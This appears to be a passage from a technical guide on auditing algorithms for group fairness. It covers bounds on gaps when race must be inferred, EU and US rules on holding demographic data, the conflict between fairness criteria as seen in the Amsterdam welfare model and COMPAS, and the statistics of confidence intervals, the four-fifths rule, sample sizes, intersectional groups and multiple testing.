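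Under the third policy, for example, the lender approves 77 of the 100 applicants in the richer neighbourhood, 70 of whom belong to A. If all 30 B applicants got loans, 47 A applicants did. If all the A applicants got loans, the number is 70. In general, when a share p of an area's applicants belongs to a group and the lender approves a share r, the share who are both in the group and approved lies between

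max(0, p + r − 1) and min(p, r)

In the poorer neighbourhood this gives between 0 and 23 successful A applicants. Across both neighbourhoods, A's approval rate could be as low as 47%, with B's at 53%, or as high as 93%, with B's at 7%. A's rate minus B's could therefore be anywhere from −6 to 86 points. Under the first policy the gap is exactly 40 points, because area fully determines who gets a loan.

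Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications from people with incomes of up to $100,000, using county, income or both to predict race. Every range contained the true gap, but the ranges were wide and all included zero. Using surname and census tract together would probably narrow them, but this could not be tested with the public data. In their second case study, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race so well that the ranges were narrow.

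A range this wide is still useful to an auditor because it shows that a single figure from the same data would depend heavily on assumptions. A lender can often avoid the problem by asking a random sample of applicants for their race, which gives it data on race and outcome for the same people. The resulting estimate still has sampling error, and it may be biased if many people don't answer.

### Measuring socio-economic status

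Income, wealth, education and occupation are the usual measures for individuals, and they can rank the same person differently. A retired homeowner, for example, may have a low income but considerable wealth. Education changes little after early adulthood, which makes it easier to compare people of different ages. For school-leavers, parents' occupations may be more informative than their own incomes. Income data may cover one person or a whole household, which is why the Dutch figures for childcare and rent benefits are not directly comparable.

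Area measures, such as a neighbourhood's poverty rate or score on a deprivation index, need only an address. But they describe places, and inferring one person's circumstances from an area's average is the ecological fallacy. Suppose a city has five districts of 1,000 people each, with a poverty rate of 40% in the deprived district and 15% in each of the others. Most residents of the deprived district are not poor, and 600 of the city's 1,000 poor people live elsewhere.

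The table shows what two audits of this city would find, one based on individual income and the other on address.

| What the model does | Gap between poor people and others | Gap between the deprived district and the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Approves 50% of poor people and 80% of others, wherever they live | 30 points | 7.5 points |
| Approves 60% of people in the deprived district and 80% elsewhere, whatever their income | 5 points | 20 points |

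In each case, an auditor using the wrong measure would detect only a quarter of the gap. An auditor who has only addresses can test whether a model disadvantages poor districts, but should not report the result as the model's effect on poor people.

Income cannot substitute for race either. In the mortgage data, Kallus and colleagues found that income was less informative about an applicant's race than county was, and that using both was very little better than using county alone.

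### Rules on holding group data

EU data protection law classes racial or ethnic origin as sensitive data, along with health and political opinions, and bans its use without a specific legal ground. Gender and income are ordinary personal data, so organisations can process them more easily. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally provided such a ground in Article 10(5) for developers of high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring and in access to essential services. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines this provision.

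Article 4a of the EU AI Act replaced a narrower rule through an amendment that IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates to 27 July 2026. It now allows the developers it covers to process sensitive data if this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that they may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must also keep the data secure, restrict its re-use, and record in writing why the processing was necessary. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

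The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. This applies only where the possible bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

The European Commission had proposed a looser test, "necessary", but the EU's data protection authorities recommended strict necessity in January 2026 (National Law Review), and the Council and Parliament adopted it. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, still concludes that the amendment weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data.

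Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias. A separate provision of the Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. It will apply from December 2027 to systems such as hiring tools, and from August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

The United States has moved towards collecting less demographic data on workers. From 1966, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on workplace discrimination, required companies with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, to file an annual form, the EEO-1. Employers used it to report the number of workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten job categories. According to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026), the reports typically covered 73,000 employers and more than 50 million workers.

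NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reports that the EEOC proposed in July 2026 to end the requirement and voted 2–1 to do so on 8 December. In its proposal, quoted in Greene's *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (2026), the agency argued that the data were not needed for enforcement and that the burden on employers and the agency outweighed the benefits. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, says that it can still subpoena the figures during an investigation. Karla Gilbride, the EEOC's general counsel under President Biden, told NPR that investigators had used the reports to decide quickly which employers to examine.

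The reports counted employees but not applicants, so nobody could use them to check whether a hiring model rejected one group more often than another. Employers can still keep the records they need for that check, but outsiders have lost a benchmark to compare a company's workforce against.

### Arguments for and against collection

The main argument for collecting group data is that without it, an organisation cannot detect discrimination and so cannot correct it. For example, nobody could have found the gap in Amsterdam's welfare model without data on applicants' nationality, even though the model did not use nationality.

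IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* sets out the case against letting organisations hold sensitive data to correct bias. Storing the data threatens privacy and can lead to stigma, and organisations might abuse the permission to hold it. Methods for building non-discriminatory AI are also immature, so people may give up some privacy without getting a fairer model. Misuse is a real danger. The Dutch benefits office held claimants' nationality and used it to score their risk.

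Lucas fears a different misuse of the data. She contends that after 2020 some companies began considering race or sex when deciding whom to interview, hire and promote, and that some paid managers for meeting diversity targets. Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democrat, replied that discrimination will continue without the data but will be harder to prove.

Inferring race is open to the same objections, because it creates a record of a person's race that they never supplied, may not know about and cannot easily correct.

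Much of the danger that Lucas and the Dutch case illustrate comes from letting group data reach the people or models that make decisions. An organisation can reduce this danger by keeping the data in a separate file that only its validator can open, although a security breach or a later change of policy could still expose it. Deleting the data removes that risk, but the organisation must then collect it again to find out whether the bias has returned.

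## Choosing a measure of fairness

Once a validator knows who belongs to which group, they choose which rates to compare. The same model can look biased against one group on one measure and against the other group on another. The main criteria compare either all members of each group, only people with the same outcome, or only people with the same prediction.

### Criteria for groups

In the formulas below, A is a person's group, S is the score, and Y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the model selects or flags the person. The vertical bar means "given".

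Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(D = 1 | A = a) is the same for every group a

Demographic parity tracks exclusion, meaning that one group gets fewer jobs or more inspections for whatever reason. Because the formula leaves out the outcome Y, a validator can use it even without reliable outcome data. Leaving out Y is also a weakness. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) objects that a firm could satisfy demographic parity by accepting qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another. This can happen unintentionally if the firm has little data on one of the groups. Demographic parity can also rule out perfect predictions. If 20% of one group and 10% of another will default, a lender that refused exactly the future defaulters would violate it.

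Equalised odds, which Hardt and his co-authors proposed instead, compares people whose outcomes were the same:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0

This is the true positive rate when y = 1 and the false positive rate when y = 0. The fairness criterion measures whether some groups are more likely than others to suffer a mistake, so a model that makes no mistakes always satisfies it.

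Equal opportunity keeps only the half of equalised odds that concerns people who merit the favourable decision. If Y = 1 means that a borrower would repay and D = 1 means that the lender approves the loan, it requires

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) is the same for every group a

In lending, where Y = 1 means the borrower repays, the false negative rate measures how often creditworthy people are denied a loan. In fraud detection, where Y = 1 means fraud, the corresponding measure is the false positive rate.

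Predictive parity starts from the prediction and looks at how often it was right:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) is the same for every group a

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are offenders, or one minus the false discovery rate. If the PPV is lower for one group, a flag is weaker evidence against its members, and staff who treat all flags alike will disturb more innocent people in that group for each offender they find.

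Calibration within groups applies the same idea to every score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) is the same for every group a, at each score s

When calibration fails, a score misleads its readers about one of the groups. COMPAS, a commercial tool, rates American defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that in data from Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a judge who treated all 7s alike would be too harsh on women.

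A calibrated model can still violate predictive parity. The people above a threshold have a range of scores, and if a larger share of them have very high scores in one group than in another, the model's positive predictions will be correct more often for that group.

### Criteria for individuals

All of these criteria concern averages, so a model can satisfy them and still treat two similar people very differently. Individual fairness rules this out. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, express it as a limit on how far two predictions may differ:

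difference between the predictions for i and j ≤ L × difference between i and j

L is a constant that sets how strict the rule is. To apply the criterion, someone must be able to measure how different two people are for the purpose at hand. For example, two university applicants may have the same grades, but one attended a much worse school. Somebody has to decide whether they are similar, because the formula does not define similarity.

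Counterfactual fairness requires that the model would have made the same prediction about a person if they had belonged to another group. The simplest test changes only the group attribute in the data, as journalists did with gender in Rotterdam's welfare model. This assumes that nothing else about the person would have changed. A fuller test also changes the inputs that group membership affects, such as which college a person attended. It requires a causal model of those effects, and people can reasonably disagree about which model is right.

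### Amsterdam's first welfare model

Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare model, sent applications with a score above 0.56 to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the following rates for the first version. "Innocent" here means that caseworkers saw nothing worth investigating.

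| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of flagged applicants who were innocent (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| Share of innocent applicants flagged (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
| Share of all applicants who were innocent and flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |

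Innocent applicants were much more likely to face an investigation if they were not Dutch, so a critic could use the false positive rate to argue that the model was too hard on non-Dutch people. A city official could argue the opposite using the false discovery rate, because a flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch.

The reason is that the two groups had different base rates, which a reader can calculate from the published figures. Among Dutch applicants, 0.3458 × 0.3960 = 13.7% were innocent and flagged. They were also 25.86% of all innocent Dutch applicants, so innocent people made up 0.137/0.2586 = 53% of the Dutch group, and the base rate was about 47%. The same calculation gives a base rate of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants. The published figures also imply true positive rates of about 44% for Dutch and 59% for non-Dutch applicants.

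These base rates may be unreliable because the label recorded whether a caseworker thought an application worth investigating, which the city admitted was partly subjective. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect non-Dutch applicants, some of the 13-point difference comes from errors in the labels, and every rate in the table except the share flagged is also wrong. The base rates are also far above the roughly 7% of welfare recipients whom caseworkers used to flag, so they describe this dataset and not the city's welfare population.

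The city chose to equalise the measure in the last row of the table because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought that measure put too much weight on efficiency. But the city's measure understates the problem for innocent people when base rates differ. Non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged by that measure, but 70% more likely when only innocent applicants are counted. Even if the city had equalised its measure exactly, innocent non-Dutch applicants would still have been about 31% more likely to be investigated than innocent Dutch applicants, given these base rates.

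### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a group has N members and a base rate of p. The model correctly flags TPR × p × N of them, where TPR is the true positive rate. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In Amsterdam, p/(1 − p) was 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch ones. If both groups had the same PPV and the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to be 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. The table below applies the formula to three invented models, using Amsterdam's base rates. In each cell, the Dutch figure comes first.

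| Model | True positive rate | False positive rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city's first model | 44%, 59% | 26%, 44% | 40%, 33% |
| Predictive parity and equal true positive rates | 50%, 50% | 25%, 42% | 36%, 36% |
| Equalised odds | 50%, 50% | 33%, 33% | 43%, 31% |
| A more accurate model | 60%, 60% | 20%, 25% | 27%, 22% |

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derived this formula and concluded from it that if a model has the same PPV in two groups with different base rates, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The exception is a model that never flags anyone wrongly, since its false positive rate is zero in both groups.

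Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions:

- Among people with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% have the outcome in each group. This is a strict form of calibration.
- People without the outcome have the same average score, x, in each group.
- People with the outcome have the same average score, y, in each group.

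A short calculation shows why the conditions clash. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal unless x = 0 and y = 1, which means that the model predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that if a model comes very close to meeting all three conditions, the groups' base rates must be nearly equal or the model's predictions must be nearly perfect.

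A developer can narrow several gaps at once without contradicting either theorem. Lighthouse Reports goes too far in writing that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. This did happen when Amsterdam corrected its model and the gap in false discovery rates grew. But the more accurate model in the last row of the table has smaller gaps than the city's on all three measures.

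Small differences may also be acceptable in practice. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) suggests that gaps of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates may be tolerable, depending on the use. Its analysis and experiments on five real datasets showed that, with a small tolerance, many models can nearly equalise false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV, even when base rates differ moderately. This was often easier when the model could select only a few people. *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder, 2022) adjusted models' outputs to improve demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together, with little loss of performance.

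*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) reports that the room for compromise shrinks as base rates diverge. It also proves that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, because groups can always differ in some way that the list does not cover.

### The COMPAS dispute

Much of this theory grew out of an argument about COMPAS. In May 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that the tool was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. Reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, where officials mainly used COMPAS to decide whom to release before trial. They matched the scores to criminal records to see who was arrested for a new offence within two years. They counted anyone with a medium or high score, from 5 to 10, as flagged. The rates below are calculated from their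 counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False discovery rate | 37% | 41% |

ProPublica emphasised the false positive rates. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias and argued for predictive parity. COMPAS did well by that standard, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants were arrested again. Other researchers found that the scores were also roughly calibrated by race.

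Both sides calculated correctly. Because the base rates were 51% and 39% and the positive predictive values were nearly equal, the error rates had to differ, as they did in Amsterdam.

Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had ignored the base rates and inflated the false positive rate by counting medium scores as flags. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the disparity was even larger when only high scores counted. By that measure, Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not reoffend. It adds that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and gender with similar criminal histories and the same record of later reoffending.

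In another reply, ProPublica wrongly concluded that white defendants with a medium or high score were more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with such a score. It based this on the finding that a medium or high score multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 2.23 for white defendants and by 1.61 for Black defendants. But white defendants started from a lower base rate, so even with the larger multiplier, fewer of those with such a score reoffended (59%, against 63% of Black defendants, by ProPublica's own counts).

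Whether the gap in false positive rates matters depends on how courts use the scores. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives a longer sentence to everyone with a high-risk score. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the added time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a high-risk score adds a year, ProPublica's figures imply that, among defendants who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve an average of about 2.6 months more than white defendants.

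Chouldechova calculated that removing this gap while keeping predictive parity would require COMPAS to miss about 70% of Black reoffenders, instead of 28%. She suggests that it may be better to give up predictive parity, for instance by using different thresholds for the two groups.

The exact figures in the dispute are less certain than they appear. ProPublica matched people by name and date of birth, and found errors in about 4% of a sample of matches. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important problem in the two-year datasets.

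### The case against parity measures

Corbett-Davies and Goel, who contend that ProPublica and Northpointe both used poor measures, propose estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one threshold to everybody. The threshold depends on the harms and benefits of the decision. If the benefit of preventing a violent crime is four times the harm of detaining someone, a court should detain people whose risk is at least 25%. People with equal risks then get equal treatment, but error rates will usually differ between groups because the groups have different distributions of risk, a problem known as inframarginality.

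Corbett-Davies and Goel used the Broward County data to show what equal false positive rates would require. The least harmful way to equalise them is to lower a 25% risk threshold to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for Black defendants. (The 2018 text assigns these numbers to the wrong groups, as its own discussion makes clear.) A court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk, which violates individual fairness if similarity means similar risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that both groups could lose, because white defendants would face needless detention and Black communities would suffer most of the crimes committed by released Black defendants.

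False positive rates can also fall for bad reasons. Suppose a court detains 100 of the 400 Black defendants who would not reoffend, a rate of 25%. Police then start arresting people for minor drug offences and bring in 100 more low-risk Black defendants, none of whom would reoffend. The court releases them all, which lowers the false positive rate to 20% (100 of 500) without helping anyone.

A developer can lower the false positive rate by making the model worse. In the Broward data, Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the risk estimates for Black defendants until the false positive rates were equal. The model then ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender only 57% of the time, compared with 76% before and the 50% expected from guessing.

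They also criticise calibration. Suppose half the applicants in a mostly Black postcode have a 5% risk of default and half have a 35% risk. A bank that looks only at the postcode will give everyone there a score of 20%. The score is calibrated, but if the bank lends only to people who score below 10%, it will reject everyone in the postcode, including the half whose risk is 5%. Banks once discriminated in a similar way by refusing to lend in certain neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining.

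In one defence of error-rate measures, Hardt and colleagues argue that equalised odds gives organisations a reason to collect better data, because poor predictions then harm the organisations rather than the disadvantaged group. The Broward data count against this argument. Corbett-Davies and Goel's predictions were about equally good at ranking defendants of both races, yet the false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants.

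A stronger reply is that COMPAS predicts arrests rather than crimes, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police catch Black offenders at a higher rate than white ones, the data overstate the difference in base rates, and a model that fits them well will overstate Black defendants' risk. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) therefore rejects the usual claim that fairness makes predictions less accurate. It argues that a fairness constraint can correct a distortion in the arrest data, so a model that tests as less accurate on those data may not actually be less accurate.

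Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that arrests are a biased label, but they would change the label, for example by predicting only arrests for violent crime, which they consider less prone to this error. Rearrest rates for violent crime still differed in the Broward data, at 21% for Black defendants and 12% for white defendants. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that no reliable data exist on who actually commits crimes. Without such data, nobody can tell whether equalising error rates would correct the bias in the labels, overcorrect it or fall short.

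Using a single threshold also assumes that a mistake does the same harm whoever suffers it. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm, which could justify separate thresholds. Their argument is therefore strongest where the label is sound and mistakes do similar harm across groups. Where either condition fails, a gap in error rates is a useful warning, though equalising the rates may not be the right fix.

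### From the stakes to a measure

The choice of measure should begin with the label, Y. If Y records past decisions or uneven enforcement, every measure that uses it has the same fault. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a study by Sariola and colleagues in which rebalanced hiring data appeared to produce parity on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers checked the result against data from an audit study. If the label is doubtful, a validator should compare selection rates and look for a second measure of the outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with patients' health.

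If the label is sound, the next step is to ask who can be hurt and how.

| Question about the decision | Rates to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Should every group get a similar share, whatever the prediction? | Selection rates | Telling people about a public service |
| Does a wrong flag harm the person flagged? | False positive rates | Fraud investigations |
| Does the model miss people who need or merit help? | True positive rates | Extra medical care |
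| Do staff treat every flag as equally strong evidence? | False discovery rates | Choosing whom to inspect |
| Do staff read the score and make their own decision? | Outcomes at each score (calibration) | A judge setting bail |

Rankings and advertisements also need measures of exposure, since people lower down a list get less attention.

Several rows may apply to the same decision. Bell and colleagues give the example of a school that predicts which pupils will fail ninth grade and offers them tutoring. The school may want to select similar shares of privileged and underprivileged pupils, and also to avoid missing more of the pupils who need help in one group than in the other. If it cannot do both, it should prioritise preventing the worse harm, which is probably leaving a struggling pupil without a tutor. In Amsterdam, the main harm was a needless investigation, so the false positive rate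 would have suited the city's purpose better than the measure it chose.

An organisation should choose its fairness measure and the largest gap between groups it will tolerate before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can pick whichever measure makes its model look fair. Bell and colleagues recommend involving the people the model affects, since they know most about the harms. The organisation should also publish the four counts in the confusion matrix for each group. Amsterdam gave these counts to Lighthouse Reports, which could then calculate the measures the city had not chosen.

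## Estimating a gap and its uncertainty

A validator can only calculate a fairness measure for the people in a dataset, but the organisation needs to know the gap among the people it will score in future. The dataset should therefore exclude anyone in the training data, because models usually make fewer mistakes on cases they were trained on. It should also resemble the population the model will score. Rotterdam's training data contained far too many rule-breakers, so a false discovery rate calculated from it would have been far too low.

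### Differences, ratios and intervals

A gap can be measured as a difference or a ratio, and the two can give different impressions. Suppose a lender approves 95% of white applicants and 85% of Black applicants. The ratio of approval rates is 0.89, which looks modest, but the lender rejects Black applicants three times as often as white applicants (15% against 5%). The difference is 10 percentage points whether the validator compares approvals or rejections.

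Either figure depends partly on who happened to be in the sample. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true gap in about 95% of samples. For a difference between two rates, the interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the denominators of those rates. For a false positive rate, n counts only the people without the outcome. Among defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data who were not rearrested, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants and 349 of 1,488 white defendants had a medium or high score. The gap is 21.4 percentage points, with an interval from 18.2 to 24.5, so chance does not plausibly explain it.

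The formula is unreliable for small groups when a rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model flags none of 12 innocent people, the formula treats that group's rate as exactly zero, with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which the software toolbox *meval* (2025) uses for simple rates, runs from 0% to 24% for the same group.

For measures without a convenient formula, such as the ratio between the best- and worst-treated of five groups, analysts use the bootstrap:

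1. Draw a new sample from the test data at random, putting each person back after drawing them, so that some people appear several times and others not at all. Draw separately within each group so that every group keeps its size.
2. Calculate the gap in the new sample.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the results. The middle 95% form the interval.

*Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness corrections to an early warning system, used 5,000 such samples for each figure. Its smallest group was 42 people of unknown gender. The model stayed fixed, so the intervals do not show how much retraining would change the gap. They also leave out any error in the labels or in inferred group membership. If the same person submitted several applications, the analyst should resample people instead of applications, or the interval will usually be too narrow.

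### The four-fifths rule and the significance test

Under American hiring guidelines, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints the full text. The EEOC is close to withdrawing the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

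The usual significance test divides the gap by the amount of variation expected if both groups really had the same rate. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, give the formula as

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

where p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96. Two invented employers show how the rule and the test can disagree.

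| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 48 of 80 (60%) | 10,000 of 20,000 (50%) |
| Selected from group B | 12 of 30 (40%) | 9,600 of 20,000 (48%) |
| Ratio | 0.67 (fails four-fifths) | 0.96 (passes) |
| z | 1.9 (not significant) | 4.0 (significant) |
| 95% interval for the difference | −1 to 41 points | 1 to 3 points |

The four-fifths rule tests whether the observed gap is large, regardless of the number of people. If the small employer had selected three more people from group B, the ratio would have been 0.83. Even if both groups had the same underlying selection rate of 55%, group B's ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance about one time in seven.

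The z-test is used to judge whether chance alone could easily have produced a gap this large. With enough applicants, even a trivial gap is statistically significant. The large employer's gap is almost certainly real, but it is at most about 3 points.

Bommasani and colleagues count adverse impact only when a gap fails both tests, so they would find it at neither employer. This doesn't rule out adverse impact at the small employer, whose data are compatible with both no gap and a gap of 41 points. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines permit evidence from a longer period or from similar uses of the same procedure elsewhere.

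A better approach is to compare the whole interval with the tolerance the organisation chose in advance. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) recommends allowing such an audit to be inconclusive. With a tolerance of 5 points, the large employer passes and the small employer's result is inconclusive. This approach also avoids rewarding employers for having little data, as a rule that clears every non-significant gap would. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) builds measures from hypothesis tests for a similar reason, and its experiments showed that these measures encourage organisations to collect more data.

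The 0.8 threshold is a convention, and more data would not settle whether to use it or another. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which a language model ranked the résumés of equally qualified candidates for real job advertisements. Between white men and Black men, the ratio of selection rates averaged 0.763 (bootstrap interval 0.759 to 0.768). About 55% of the screening scenarios fell below 0.8, but only 21% fell below 0.666, an alternative threshold based on statistical significance.

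Some writers also misstate the rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference between selection rates, as Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) do in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. An employer that selected 15% of one group and 5% of another would pass that test, although the ratio of the two rates is only 0.33.

### How many people an audit needs

To estimate a single rate to within a margin of d, the validator needs about

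n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

people, where p is a rough guess at the rate. Suppose a lender expects a false positive rate of 20% in a minority group and wants to know it to within 5 points. The formula gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025 = 246. These must all be reliable borrowers. If 20% of the group defaults, the lender needs 308 members of the group. If the group makes up 5% of applicants, an ordinary random sample must contain about 6,200 people, and the lender must know whether each of them repaid. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would require four times as many.

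Detecting a gap between two groups takes a different calculation. For an 80% chance of a significant result, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people. If the true false positive rates are 20% and 30%, that is about 290 reliable borrowers per group. If they are 20% and 25%, it is about 1,090.

Adding people from the majority group reduces the margin of error very little. If the small employer had data on 80,000 applicants from group A instead of 80, its margin of error would shrink only from 21 points to 18, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 30 people in group B. Sampling extra members of the smaller group is therefore often more efficient than enlarging the whole test set.

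### Intersections of groups

Checking gender and ethnicity separately can miss a serious gap. In this invented example, the four groups are the same size.

| Approval rate | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| White | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model satisfies demographic parity by gender and by race, yet it approves Black women less than half as often as Black men. Kearns and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

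Checking every combination of demographic attributes can leave too few people in each group for a precise estimate. Two genders, five ethnic groups, four age bands and three income bands make 120 groups, so a test set of 6,000 people has an average of 50 in each. If 40 of them are reliable borrowers, a false positive rate of 20% has a margin of error of 12 percentage points, and many groups will be smaller than average.

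Ferrara and colleagues calculated when a group is too small for their test to detect a disadvantage. When a model rejects half of all applicants, the test detects a disadvantage in a group of ten only if the model rejects at least nine of them. When the model rejects 90% of applicants, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a group of fewer than about 35 people, even if the model rejects all of them.

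Their test switches to Bayesian inference when any of the four cells (selected or rejected, inside or outside the group) contains fewer than 30 people. It starts by treating all selection rates as equally likely, updates this assumption with the observed counts, and simulates many plausible values of the gap. For the small employer, this gives a range of roughly −1 to 39 points. The Bayesian method adds little here because its starting assumption contributes almost no information.

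Partial pooling does add information, by letting each group borrow from the others. It replaces a group's own rate with a weighted average:

estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

The term τ² is the variance of the true rates across groups, which the analyst estimates from all the groups, and σ²/n is the sampling variance of this group's rate. Suppose the overall false positive rate is 20% and the true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points across groups. If the model flagged 5 of the 10 innocent people in a group, the raw rate is 50%, but w is only 0.14, so the pooled estimate is 24%. A group with 400 innocent people and a raw rate of 35% has a w of 0.86 and a pooled estimate of 33%. For an intersection such as Black women, the analyst can pool towards the rate predicted from the separate effects of race and gender.

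Pooled estimates are more accurate on average, but they shrink real gaps. If the model really flags half the innocent people in the group of 10, pooling will hide most of the problem until there is more data. The validator should report the raw counts alongside the pooled figures.

Methods designed for small groups also have limits. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) obtained useful estimates for Black patients in a COVID-19 risk model, even with only 11 false negatives in that group. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the intervals were still too wide to be useful.

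### Correcting for many tests

A validator who tests more groups can expect more false alarms. If a model treats 20 groups identically and the validator runs an independent test at the 5% level on each, the chance of at least one significant gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the gaps reported. The validator sorts the p-values (the probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal) and gives each one a limit of its rank × 0.05 / the number of tests. With five tests:

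| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 |

The third p-value is the last one within its limit, so the validator reports the first three gaps. It would report four without a correction and only one with Bonferroni.

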